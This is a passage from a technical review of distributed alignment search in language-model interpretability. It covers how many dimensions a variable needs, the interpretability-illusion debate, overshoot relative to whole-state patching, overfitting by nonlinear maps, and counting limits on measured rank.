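where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The boundary is a continuous number, so gradient descent can move it. The temperature β controls how sharp the mask is. With a = 0, b = 100 and β = 50, coordinate 50 takes 53% of its value from the source and coordinate 150 takes 26%. Training lowers β from 50 to 0.1, by which point the first figure is 100% and the second is 0%. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round every mask value to 0 or 1, which leaves an ordinary subspace interchange.

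They looked at 100 of their runs. In some, the mask shrank to nothing, which they treat as a failure to find the variable. In the others, each variable ended with 5% to 10% of the space, or about 205 to 410 dimensions. IIA stayed stable in these runs while the mask shrank, so the larger masks earlier in training were unnecessary.

Fewer than 205 dimensions may be enough, since each variable here has only two values and a single direction might hold it. Wu and colleagues' stated objective contains only the prediction loss, with no penalty for a wide mask, so training does little to remove directions that don't increase the loss. They also gave both variables the same width when they searched for two at once. Running ordinary DAS at ranks 1, 2, 4 and so on, at the site that Boundless DAS identified, would show how much smaller the subspace could be.

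### Checking what else a subspace changes

IIA measured only on the target variable doesn't penalise a subspace for copying too much. RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, therefore also tests whether other attributes stay the same. Each entity has several attributes, such as the country, continent and language of Paris. If the base is Paris and the source is Tokyo, copying a subspace for the country should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The overall score is the average of the share of tests in which the target attribute takes the source's value and the share in which the other attributes keep their base values.

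Suppose we add a third coordinate to the four-value model, with +1 for singular and −1 for plural, and the model determines grammatical number from its sign. Every test pair differs in both direction and number, and we want to copy only the direction.

| Subspace copied | Direction changes | Number stays the same | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One direction in the plane, at best | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
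| The plane | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Everything | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Only the plane gets a perfect average. The average is 0.50 at both ends, because doing nothing is perfectly selective and copying everything is perfectly effective. An average slightly above 0.50 is therefore a poor result, even though it may look like partial success.

The penalty covers only the attributes in the test. If the activation had 20 more coordinates that affected neither output, a subspace could include all of them and still score 1.00, so one still has to look for the smallest k.

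Steele and colleagues describe RAVEL as the closest benchmark to their method, and a similar score can be calculated for their experiment with the sorting rule, in which an object's colour determines who receives it. The score averages how often an intervention changes its target and how often it leaves the other variable unchanged. In Falcon3-3B, a subspace trained to change the reported colour always did so, but it also changed the recipient in 49% of cases, for a score of about 0.75. A subspace trained to change the recipient always did so, but it also changed the colour in 29% of cases, for a score of about 0.85. Measuring only changes to the target would give both subspaces a perfect score.

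### Colours in paintings: a curve that levels off by rank four

The rank sweep by Steele and colleagues on Qwen2.5-3B, which the first section used to illustrate thresholds, produces the curve with the clearest shape here.

| Subspace | Share switched to the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| Random, rank 1 | 0.583 |
| Difference of means, rank 1 | 0.583 |
| Trained, rank 1 | 0.883 |
| Trained, rank 2 | 0.967 |
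| Trained, ranks 4, 8 and 16 | 1.000 |

The difference of means is the direction between the average activations for the two kinds of context. It did no better than a random direction, while a trained direction of the same rank succeeded 30 percentage points more often. Success at a given rank therefore depends heavily on how one chooses the directions, and a curve built from untrained directions could have led to a much higher estimate of the rank needed.

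The differences between the trained subspaces may rest on very few items, even though the curve looks smooth. Steele and colleagues give 200 held-out items per seed for a comparison across three seeds. The figures in the table come from a single seed and don't fit 200 items, since 0.883 of 200 is 176.6. They do fit 53, 58 and 60 successes out of 60 for ranks 1, 2 and 4, and 35 for the random direction (or the same proportions of a multiple of 60). If the test had 60 items, ranks 2 and 4 differ by two. If two equally good subspaces disagreed on two items, there would be a 50% chance that both disagreements favored the same subspace. Ranks 1 and 4 differ by seven items, and the corresponding chance is 1.6%.

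Rank 1 averaged 0.96 over the three seeds, higher than the score in the table. It reached 1.00 in single runs on Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B. One direction may therefore be enough for this variable on these prompts, and four is a safe upper bound.

Adjusting for the floor also changes the estimated number of dimensions. With 0.583 as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, the adjusted scores at ranks 1 and 2 are 72% and 92%. A threshold of 85% therefore gives one dimension on the raw scores and two on the adjusted ones.

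That floor is surprisingly high. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions contains on average 1/2,048 of the squared difference between two activations, so copying it should barely change anything. Steele and colleagues attribute the floor to a "full-magnitude" splice that leaks the painting's colour through any direction. Their edit may therefore move the activation further than the interchange formula does, or the model may already give the painting's colour on many items without an edit. The score at k = 0 would help distinguish these explanations. The missing score at k = d matters less, because no whole-state score can exceed 1.000.

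### Truthfulness: peaks too flat to count

In the truthfulness study by Cho and colleagues, scores peaked at one to five dimensions with DAS and at two to eight with partial least squares, a supervised projection.

Their version of DAS extracts the activations once, exchanges subspaces between the stored activations of correct and incorrect answers, and trains for a change in a classifier's prediction. The language model never processes the edited activations, so the method doesn't measure their effect on the model's output. The loss combines the classifier's accuracy, the success of the exchange and a penalty that keeps the directions orthogonal.

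If the classifier is linear, one dimension is always enough to change its prediction. Its score is wᵀh plus a constant, so copying the source's component along w into the base gives the base the source's score. This would hold however many dimensions the language model used for correctness. In the experiment that edited the running model, Cho and colleagues added a single direction to the activations of Qwen2-7B. This changed the share of wrong answers from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, but the experiment did not compare ranks.

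The peaks are also very flat. The table gives the AUC for one dimension and for the best number of dimensions, with that number in brackets.

| Model | DAS, one | DAS, best | Projection, one | Projection, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 (5) | 0.718 | 0.758 (3) |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 | 0.784 (1) | 0.750 | 0.791 (3) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 (3) | 0.887 | 0.919 (5) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 (3) | 0.860 | 0.902 (5) |
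| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 (3) | 0.828 | 0.896 (5) |

With DAS, the best rank scores at most 0.011 higher than a single dimension. The DAS results come from one random seed, and in the projection sweep these models' scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between parts of the data, so the rank at which such a small peak appears could easily be due to chance. If we take the smallest rank within 0.02 of the best score, all five models need one dimension.

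The projection gains more from extra dimensions, between 0.032 and 0.068 in these models. But on the three larger models, a single direction from DAS beats the projection's best result. The extra dimensions may therefore compensate for a poorly chosen first direction. Partial least squares chooses that direction by covariance with the labels, which doesn't necessarily give the most accurate classifier.

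The position of a peak can be unstable. Qwen2-7B peaked at 5 dimensions in the main projection sweep, but at 12 on the same questions in a second sweep, which applied one simpler set of settings to four datasets.

| Dimensions | Main sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| 2 | 0.882 | 0.894 |
| 3 | 0.892 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 0.896 | 0.918 |
| 8 | 0.890 | 0.924 |
| 12 | – | 0.929 |
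| 16 | 0.876 | 0.927 |
| 32 | 0.843 | 0.892 |

The main sweep skipped 12 dimensions, so it could not have found a peak there, but its curve was already falling at 8, where the second sweep's was still rising. Cho and colleagues attribute the second sweep's peak to noise, because the difference between 8 and 12 dimensions is 0.005, less than the standard deviation between folds of 0.013 to 0.017. Noise is a good explanation for the choice of 12 over 8, but not for the gap of 0.051 between the two sweeps at 16 dimensions. That gap suggests that the settings also changed the shape of the curve. With a tolerance of 0.02, the main sweep gives two dimensions and the second gives five, so the sweeps still disagree, but by less.

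### Everyday concepts: 1,180 dimensions from a permutation test

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose the rank before running any intervention, and their number is much larger. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, they gave models a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. The descriptions came from a database of 1,854 everyday objects, and each prompt included up to 48 examples. For Llama-3.1 70B, they selected a 1,180-dimensional subspace of the 8,192-dimensional activations.

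They first looked for coordinates in which the last token's activations agree across the middle and late layers. To decide how many to keep, they shuffled the concepts separately at each layer, so that the "moon" row at one layer might line up with the "chair" row at another. As in parallel analysis, they kept the components whose eigenvalues exceeded the 95th percentile of the corresponding eigenvalues from 500 shuffles. This test counts the directions that several layers share beyond chance. But each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so layers share a lot of information whether or not the model's answer depends on it.

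The ranks they selected in other models support this reading.

| Model | Width of activation | Layers compared | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 8,192 | 42 | 1,180 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 14 | 1,221 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4,096 | 16 | 1,245 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4,096 | 16 | 1,250 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 7 | 1,292 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 5 | 1,537 |

The narrowest model keeps the most dimensions, 75% of its width, while the widest keeps 14%. The number also tends to be higher when the test compared fewer layers, perhaps because a few neighbouring layers have more in common than 42 do. Six models are too few to separate the effects of width, number of layers and model family. But the count clearly depends on more than how many directions a model needs to name an object. It also can't exceed the number of concepts, because a matrix with 1,854 rows has a rank of at most 1,854.

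Xu and colleagues tested the chosen subspace with interventions. They corrupted the prompt, copied the subspace from a clean run, and measured how much of the lost log-probability of the correct word came back. In Llama-3.1 70B with 24 examples, copying the subspace at about layer 42 recovered 98% when the final description was corrupted, and copying it at about layer 40 recovered 91% when the descriptions in the examples were corrupted. Random subspaces of the same size recovered far less. Deleting the subspace lowered the log-probability by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers but left part of the performance intact, so the model has other ways to reach the answer.

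At the right layer, 1,180 dimensions recover 98% of the full difference between clean and corrupted runs, so by this measure they are very nearly sufficient. This reference is stricter than whole-state patching at one site whenever that site transmits only part of the difference. However, the result doesn't rule out a recovery of 97% at rank 300. Xu and colleagues also evaluated six other sizes from 64 to 2,048, but only to check that the size selected by the permutation test was reasonable. Estimating a sufficient rank would instead require finding the smallest size that comes within a stated tolerance of whole-state patching.

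### The carry digit: half the space and almost no control

The carry study used Boundless DAS on two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised fine-tuning and the other after all post-training. The variable is whether a carry enters a given column of an addition. In 4,325 + 2,142 = 6,467, no carry enters the tens column. If a swap inserts one, the model should answer 6,477. The swap succeeds only if the model produces that entire answer.

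| Version of the model | Dimensions in the mask (of 4,096) | Predicted answer, 256 tuning pairs | Predicted answer, 64 held-out pairs | Target digit changes | Other digits stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2,137 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 62.5% |
| After all post-training | 2,102 | 9.4% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 90.3% |

The last two columns resemble RAVEL's pair of scores. Averaging them gives 32% for the first subspace and 52% for the second. An edit that did nothing would get 50%, so by that standard the first subspace is worse than no edit and the second is hardly better.

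A mask that starts at half the space and receives no useful gradient will end near half the space, so the figure of about 2,100 dimensions does not show that the carry occupies that many. Wu and colleagues' masks could shrink without loss because the swaps worked, but here the search had already failed on the tuning pairs, so the mask had little performance to preserve.

Whole-state patching didn't provide a usable reference either. In a separate experiment, the study copied the entire activations of eight tokens at layer 27, just before the model calculated the target column. This never produced the predicted answer on the 64 pairs tested. If the whole-state score is zero, multiplying it by any threshold τ also gives zero, so the formula from the first section returns a sufficient rank of zero. The formula is therefore meaningful only where whole-state patching works. The search had placed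 the masks at layer 7, so the result at layer 27 doesn't establish the ceiling for them.

Linear classifiers identified the incoming carry at the last token of the prompt with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But moving the activation along the classifier's direction did not make the predicted answer more likely than moving it along random directions did. The study suggests that the carry may be spread over several tokens or layers, or stored in a nonlinear form. Other explanations it gives are that the sites, the optimisation or the assumption of a single carry variable could be at fault. Measuring a rank curve for the carry would first require a site where copying the whole activation reliably changes the answer.

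## How the training objective can make a small subspace look sufficient

DAS selects the subspace that best produces the predicted output when copied from one run to another. Its loss doesn't depend on whether the model normally uses that subspace. The sufficient rank can therefore be low just because gradient descent found an effective edit, even if the model stores the variable somewhere else or in more dimensions.

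### A direction made from two unrelated parts

As the gradient calculation showed, copying a direction has an effect only if the source and base activations differ along it and the output responds to movement along it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that these two properties can come from different directions. The paper calls a direction disconnected if the output does not depend on it, and the disconnected directions that matter here are those along which the activation varies with the input. A dormant direction is one that could change the output, but along which the activation does not vary across ordinary inputs. A direction halfway between the two has both properties.

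Their example is a linear network with three hidden units that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The direction halfway between the first two units is (0.71, 0.71, 0), and the base's coordinate along it is 0.71 while the source's is 3.54. Copying the source's coordinate into the base adds 2 to each of the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, although the third unit still has its base value.

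| Part copied | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Single direction with the largest effect | (3.00, 2.53, 4.26) | 9.3 |
| Whole activation | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The fourth row shows that adding a dimension to a sufficient subspace can make it insufficient. The plane of units 1 and 2 contains the halfway direction, but copying the whole plane has no effect because it sets the dormant unit to the source's value of 0.

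The halfway direction also has exactly the same effect as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the illusion depends on the mechanism, not the size of the effect, so comparing effect sizes would not reveal it here. The best single direction overshoots to 9.3.

### Evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in the smallest GPT-2 model as it performed indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads a sentence that introduces Mary and John and then has John hand some milk to someone. The sentence stops before the recipient, and the model should complete it with "Mary", the name that appears only once. An earlier analysis found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little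 to the task.

They trained one direction with DAS on this MLP's 3,072 hidden activations and another on the residual stream after the layer. Each edit was meant to make the model prefer the repeated name. The MLP's output matrix maps the 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so it ignores at least 2,304 dimensions. No direction in the residual stream is ignored by all later components, so they used the directions ignored by the three main heads that read the signal.

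The table shows the average fall in the logit difference between the two names, as a percentage of the original difference, and the percentage of edits that made the model answer with the repeated name. A fall of 100% means the preference for the correct name is gone on average.

| Part copied | MLP, fall | MLP, IIA | Residual stream, fall | Residual stream, IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
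| Trained direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

All three edits work in the residual stream. In the MLP, removing the part of the trained direction that the output matrix maps to zero eliminates most of the direction's effect, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer.

Using more dimensions doesn't solve the problem. Copying a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP lowered the logit difference by 62%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of its directions into an ignored part and a remainder, and copied all 200 resulting directions. This larger subspace contains the first one, but copying it lowered the logit difference by only 17%. The same step in the residual stream barely changed the effect, from 190% to 200%.

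The most telling control replaced the MLP's weights with random ones when training the direction, while the real MLP kept supplying its normal output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than before. Because the random weights contain no learned information about names, almost any MLP between the heads that write a signal and the heads that read it could contain such a direction.

They found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. For example, they tried to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by copying one direction from a prompt about the Colosseum. Trained directions often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction or copied the MLP's whole activation. They also showed that such a one-dimensional patch implies a small change to the layer's weights with nearly the same effect. This may explain why researchers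 can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

### The reply, and what remains disputed

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their first objection is that the test for an illusion can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, even the direction for unit 3, (0, 0, 1), has an ignored part, because raising unit 3 by 2 and lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along that remainder moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect.

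However, this calculation doesn't rescale the remainder to length 1, which a subspace interchange requires. Rescaling removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss larger. The rescaled direction is (0, 0.89, 0.45), and copying it gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The halfway direction has the same remainder after rescaling, so it also keeps its full effect. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction is left once the ignored part is removed, and the test can't separate good directions from bad ones. The comparison can be informative in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

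A more general objection is that inputs move activations through some part of the space, and there is no reason to expect this part to exclude directions that the next matrix ignores. Wu and colleagues therefore agree that cases like the one in the MLP will be common, but regard them as facts about the representation.

They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, seeing an IIA of about 4% in a model with 91.6% accuracy on the task as a failure to find anything. They show that a fall in the logit difference can be misleading, since an edit that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the difference by about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued for this measure because several components usually contribute to one signal, so changing a single component rarely flips the answer. A result in the reply supports their argument. DAS reached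 an IIA of about 48% on the combined attention output of layer 8 but 0% on every head separately, so a low IIA at one component doesn't show that the component contributes nothing.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can pass that test just by making the model return the source's answer, and it may not work for any other fact. The experiment on names doesn't have this weakness, because its test set used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

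The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and cancel each other, so copying one would reveal a real effect that is normally hidden. They find this unlikely because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP along the way and because random weights give the same result. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure". The toy network can't settle this, because rotating its hidden axes makes the halfway direction look like the unit that carries the number.

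Both views have the same practical consequence for counting dimensions. Replacing the MLP's entire activation doesn't push the model towards the other name, so finding that a rank of one is sufficient there would show that a one-dimensional edit can push it that way, not how many dimensions the model uses to pass the signal on.

### How often a trained direction exceeds the whole state

The trained direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, also had a larger effect than the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how often this happens. It happens if the activation's remaining directions would move the output back, as derived in an earlier section.

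They began at the readout, where patching the whole state changes the log odds by exactly as much as replacing the entire input, a change they call the total effect. They trained single directions in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks such as subject–verb agreement, sentiment and indirect object identification. When they used cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, patching along the trained direction changed the log odds by more than the total effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of model and task where some direction could do so. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model.

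Cross-entropy rewards a direction for making the source's answer more likely than whole-state patching does. The loss is the negative log-probability of that answer, so it keeps falling until the probability reaches 1. Suppose whole-state patching gives the answer a probability of 0.90, for a loss of 0.105. A direction that raises the probability to 0.99 has a loss of 0.010, so training favors it, even though it gives log odds of 4.6 and whole-state patching gives 2.2.

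This explanation fits 27 of the 28 exceptions. In those 27, the base's answer was always "ever", to which the models already gave a median probability of at most 0.006. Lowering its logit further would increase the log odds but barely reduce the cross-entropy, so training on cross-entropy would do little to lower it.

Changing only the loss removed most of the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the same initial directions but minimised the squared difference between a direction's effect on each pair and that pair's total effect. The trained directions' effects differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%. With a third loss, which compares the model's next-token distribution with that of the source run, each model's median effect was between 0.91 and 1.06 times the total effect.

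The excess was about the same when the source differed from the base only in number as when the noun itself also differed, as it does in some agreement tasks. This suggests that the excess isn't caused by a second feature, such as the noun's identity, pulling the output the other way and making the whole-state effect too small.

Directions were trained with DAS inside six models with up to about a billion parameters, at sites that each covered one region of the sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 times the total effect, but the excess was much larger at some of them. In a movie review, copying the verb's whole activation at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 9% of the total effect, while copying one trained direction produced 86%.

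At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another region of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect.

Much of the excess inside the network comes from attention. A trained direction can make later positions attend more to the edited position, even where whole-state patching leaves that attention low. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention weights at their base-run values, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, but whole-state patching kept 90% of its summed effect.

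### Why IIA and new test pairs can miss the excess

IIA doesn't measure how far an intervention succeeds beyond flipping the output, so it can miss the excess. DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 cases at the readout. In 317 of them, DAS and whole-state patching both got every test pair right, so their IIA was the same. In another 555, DAS had significantly higher IIA than whole-state patching, because its extra effect also flipped some pairs on which the model's own effect was too weak.

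Testing on held-out pairs reveals a direction that works only for the names or objects in the training set. It does not remove the excess, which mostly comes from a shift that all pairs share and that also works on new names. On indirect object identification with two names, DAS exceeded the total effect on new templates in all 13 cases. On the test prompts of RAVEL, it did so in 223 of the 224 cases where an excess was possible. Changing the sentence construction between training and test is a harder test than changing the vocabulary, because the possible excess often disappeared when the construction changed, and the actual excess disappeared with it.

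All this makes a sufficient rank of one weaker evidence that the representation is one-dimensional. The usual threshold sets a minimum share of the whole-state score but no maximum. At the verb in the movie review, the trained direction would pass even a threshold of nine times the whole-state effect.

A mean effect can also hide failures. Suppose one direction produces 1.9 times the whole-state effect on half of the pairs and no effect on the other half. Its mean is 95% of the whole-state effect, which meets a 95% threshold at rank one. IIA would reveal this failure, because overshooting on one pair can't make up for failing on another. Both scores are therefore worth reporting, and the edit's effect is worth comparing with the whole-state effect on each pair.

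Even that stricter test is weak at the readout if all pairs contrast the same two answers, because copying the one direction that separates those answers nearly reproduces the whole-state effect on every pair. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that raising the rank doesn't remove the excess. On indirect object identification with twenty possible names, the best single direction had less than the total effect, but DAS exceeded it from rank 16 onwards.

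### Flexible maps can align a network that has learned nothing

DAS first rotates the activation and then copies k of the new coordinates. One can replace the rotation with any invertible function φ. The edited activation is then

φ⁻¹[φ(h_b) + D(φ(h_s) − φ(h_b))],

where D keeps k coordinates and sets the others to zero. This would help if a model stored a variable along a curved surface, but it also makes the number k much less meaningful.

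The four-value model from the first section needs two dimensions when φ is a rotation. But if φ can be any smooth, invertible function of the plane, it can move the activations for east, north, west and south to (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). Copying the first new coordinate from the source and mapping back then gives exactly the source activation in all 12 swaps. The sufficient rank falls from two to one, although the model hasn't changed.

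*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result. If φ can be any invertible function, one can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task, under a few further assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at each layer, every possible output has some activation that produces it. Because the activations differ, φ can in effect identify the input and rearrange the activations to fit the algorithm. The paper describes this as extreme overfitting.

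In experiments, linear maps failed at the third layer of the small network that compares two pairs of objects, but nonlinear maps were nearly perfect at every layer. A sufficiently complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in a version of this network with random weights.

On indirect object identification, the nonlinear maps reached a score of 100% in untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models can't do the task even after training. In these cases, the map itself must perform much of the computation that, judging by the score, seems to happen in the model.

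Restricting φ to rotations makes this much harder. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of a linear map followed the model's own accuracy during training and came close to 100% only at the end. But the restriction doesn't remove the problems described earlier, since the direction in the three-unit network and all the directions that Tanyel and Ayvaz trained are linear. Sutter and colleagues found linear maps whose IIA exceeded the model's accuracy, and suggest that such a map may also "learn the task". A linear search can also miss a variable that the model stores nonlinearly, or overestimate its dimension.

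Testing on held-out names is more useful for detecting overfitting by flexible maps than for detecting the linear excess. When the training and test sets shared no names, the nonlinear maps did poorly on the test set. A high IIA on names seen in training is therefore unreliable if φ is complex.

### Edited activations the model would not produce

Copying part of one activation into another usually creates a combination that no input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a disc of radius 1. If the source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1), copying the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. The paper proves that for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes, copying coordinates eventually produces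 a point outside the set of natural activations.

In the four-value model, none of the 12 edited activations at rank one was an activation that the model itself produces. Copying both coordinates always gave a natural one, namely the source activation. Scores at low ranks can therefore depend on how the model treats unfamiliar activations, and whole-state patching avoids this problem at the edited site. (The rest of the run still comes from the base, so the combination of sites can be unusual.)

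Grant and colleagues compared natural and edited activations for three common methods, including Boundless DAS. For all three, the edited activations differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differ from each other. They add that this doesn't invalidate the methods. A change is harmless for many purposes if it has no effect on later layers, but harmful if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use or changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure.

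The edit in the three-unit network contains both kinds of change. Adding 2 to the first unit is harmless because the output does not depend on that unit, so the entire effect comes from adding 2 to the dormant second unit.

The length of an edit does not reliably show whether the edit is misleading. A subspace interchange never moves the activation further than whole-state patching does. In the three-unit example, the misleading edit has a length of 2.83, while harmlessly replacing the whole activation has a length of 5.66. A useful check must compare the edited activation with natural ones along the directions that affect the output.

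Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the training loss that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. In the Alpaca experiment with Boundless DAS, this term reduced the divergence between edited and natural activations without lowering accuracy. A version applied only to the causal directions also improved interventions on new kinds of input in small synthetic tasks. They describe these results as a first step.

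### Controls for a rank sweep

Whole-state patching at the same site is the simplest control. A study should report its effect alongside that of each trained subspace, with an interval for the difference. If whole-state patching has no clear effect, a successful subspace isn't evidence that the model uses the site. Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend patching the whole state together with one other region of the sentence, since two regions may have an effect only in combination. They also recommend repeating the edit with attention frozen.

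On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. But CausalGym also reports selectivity, which subtracts the score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS was no better than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of the nine model sizes.

A misleading direction can have exactly the same effect as the whole state, so its mechanism needs checking too. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, through which all information at a token position must pass, and then testing the direction in other ways. They measured what each earlier component writes along their residual-stream direction, and only the heads already known to produce the position signal wrote different values for the two name orders.

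The training loss should target the effect of patching the whole state at the site, which inside the network differs from the total effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained each direction towards the total effect, its effect still exceeded that of whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 times the total effect, almost as much as with cross-entropy (0.11). When they trained towards the whole-state effect instead, the directions' effects came close to it.

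Training with squared error can lower IIA. At the readout, the median accuracy per model was 0.86 to 0.94 with squared error, 0.96 to 1.00 with cross-entropy, and 0.93 to 0.97 with whole-state patching. Squared error scores below cross-entropy partly because it removes the excess. The smaller gap to whole-state patching may mean that one direction doesn't reproduce the model's effect on every pair, and a sweep over higher ranks could test whether more dimensions close it. Inside the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained only single directions, so the rank that a squared-error search would need there is still unknown.

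Repeating the sweep on a model with the same architecture but random weights tests how much the search can achieve by itself. The search's prompts, ranks, seeds and number of training steps should stay the same. CausalGym found that DAS has some effect at every token position even in a newly initialised model, so the right baseline isn't zero. If the trained model reaches an IIA of 0.90 at rank one and the untrained model reaches 0.85, the high score is weak evidence about what the model learned to encode in that direction. Raw curves are easier to compare here than shares of the whole-state score, because an untrained model may have almost no whole-state effect to divide by.

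An untrained model also lacks the signals that a misleading direction can depend on, so a low score on an untrained model doesn't rule out a dormant pathway in the trained model. Randomising a single component, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP, is a better test for such a pathway because the rest of the model can still do the task.

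## How the choice of prompts can limit the measured rank

A subspace can pass all of these controls and still have a low rank just because the test prompts contain few values of the variable. Researchers can calculate some of these limits on rank by counting alone, before running the model.

### Limits that follow from counting

Subtracting the average of n activations from each one gives centred activations that add up to zero. Each is therefore minus the sum of the others, so together they span at most n − 1 dimensions. Similarly, if a researcher averages the activations for each of v values of a variable, the v averages span at most v − 1 dimensions after centring. The averages for ten names therefore span at most nine dimensions, whether the model's activations have 768 coordinates or 8,192.

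If all prompts share one template and differ only in the name, v − 1 is also an upper limit on the sufficient rank, because copying the whole span is then the same as patching the whole state.

Most test sets vary at least one other factor. Suppose five names each appear in four templates, which gives 20 prompts. The activation for name i in template j is

h_ij = m + a_i + b_j + c_ij,

where m is the overall average, a_i is the average effect of the name, b_j is the average effect of the template, and c_ij is whatever is specific to the combination. The name effects add up to zero and span at most four dimensions, and the template effects span at most three. If names and templates simply add, every c_ij is zero and the limit is 4 + 3 = 7. If they interact, the c_ij can span another 4 × 3 = 12 dimensions. The limit is then 19, one less than the number of prompts.

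When the base and source prompts share a template, the template effect cancels out of h_s − h_b, so the limit on the measured rank for swapping the name is lower.

| | Names and templates add | Names and templates interact |
|---|---|---|
| All variation between the 20 activations | 7 | 19 |
| Differences between names within a template | 4 | 16 |

Interactions can be useful to a model. If two yes-or-no variables x and y each have one coordinate, no linear readout can compute whether exactly one of them is true. With a third coordinate for the product xy, the readout x + y − 2xy gives the answer. Two factors with two values each then span three dimensions instead of two.

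These numbers are upper limits. For example, the four-value model from the first section could span three dimensions, but its activations lie in a plane. A measured rank close to the limit may reflect the test set, but a rank far below the limit needs another explanation.

### The same limit in recordings from the brain

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier. They often record dozens or hundreds of neurons while an animal repeats a simple task, and a few dimensions usually account for most of the variance. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) asked how much of this low dimensionality comes from the task. They note that with P separate stimuli, the participation ratio can't exceed P. Their main result extends this limit to tasks that vary continuously.

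Suppose a monkey reaches towards a target for a time T, and its neural activity needs a time τ to change appreciably. The activity can then pass through only so many clearly different patterns, and the participation ratio is at most √(2/π) · T/τ. If the direction of the reach also varies around a full circle, and activity changes appreciably over an angle Δ, there is a second factor of √(2/π) · 2π/Δ. The product is

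4T / (τΔ).

They applied this formula to recordings from two monkeys that reached in eight directions for about 600 milliseconds.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |
| Time for activity to change, τ | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Angle for activity to change, Δ | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| Limit from the task | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured participation ratio | 7.1 | 4.6 |

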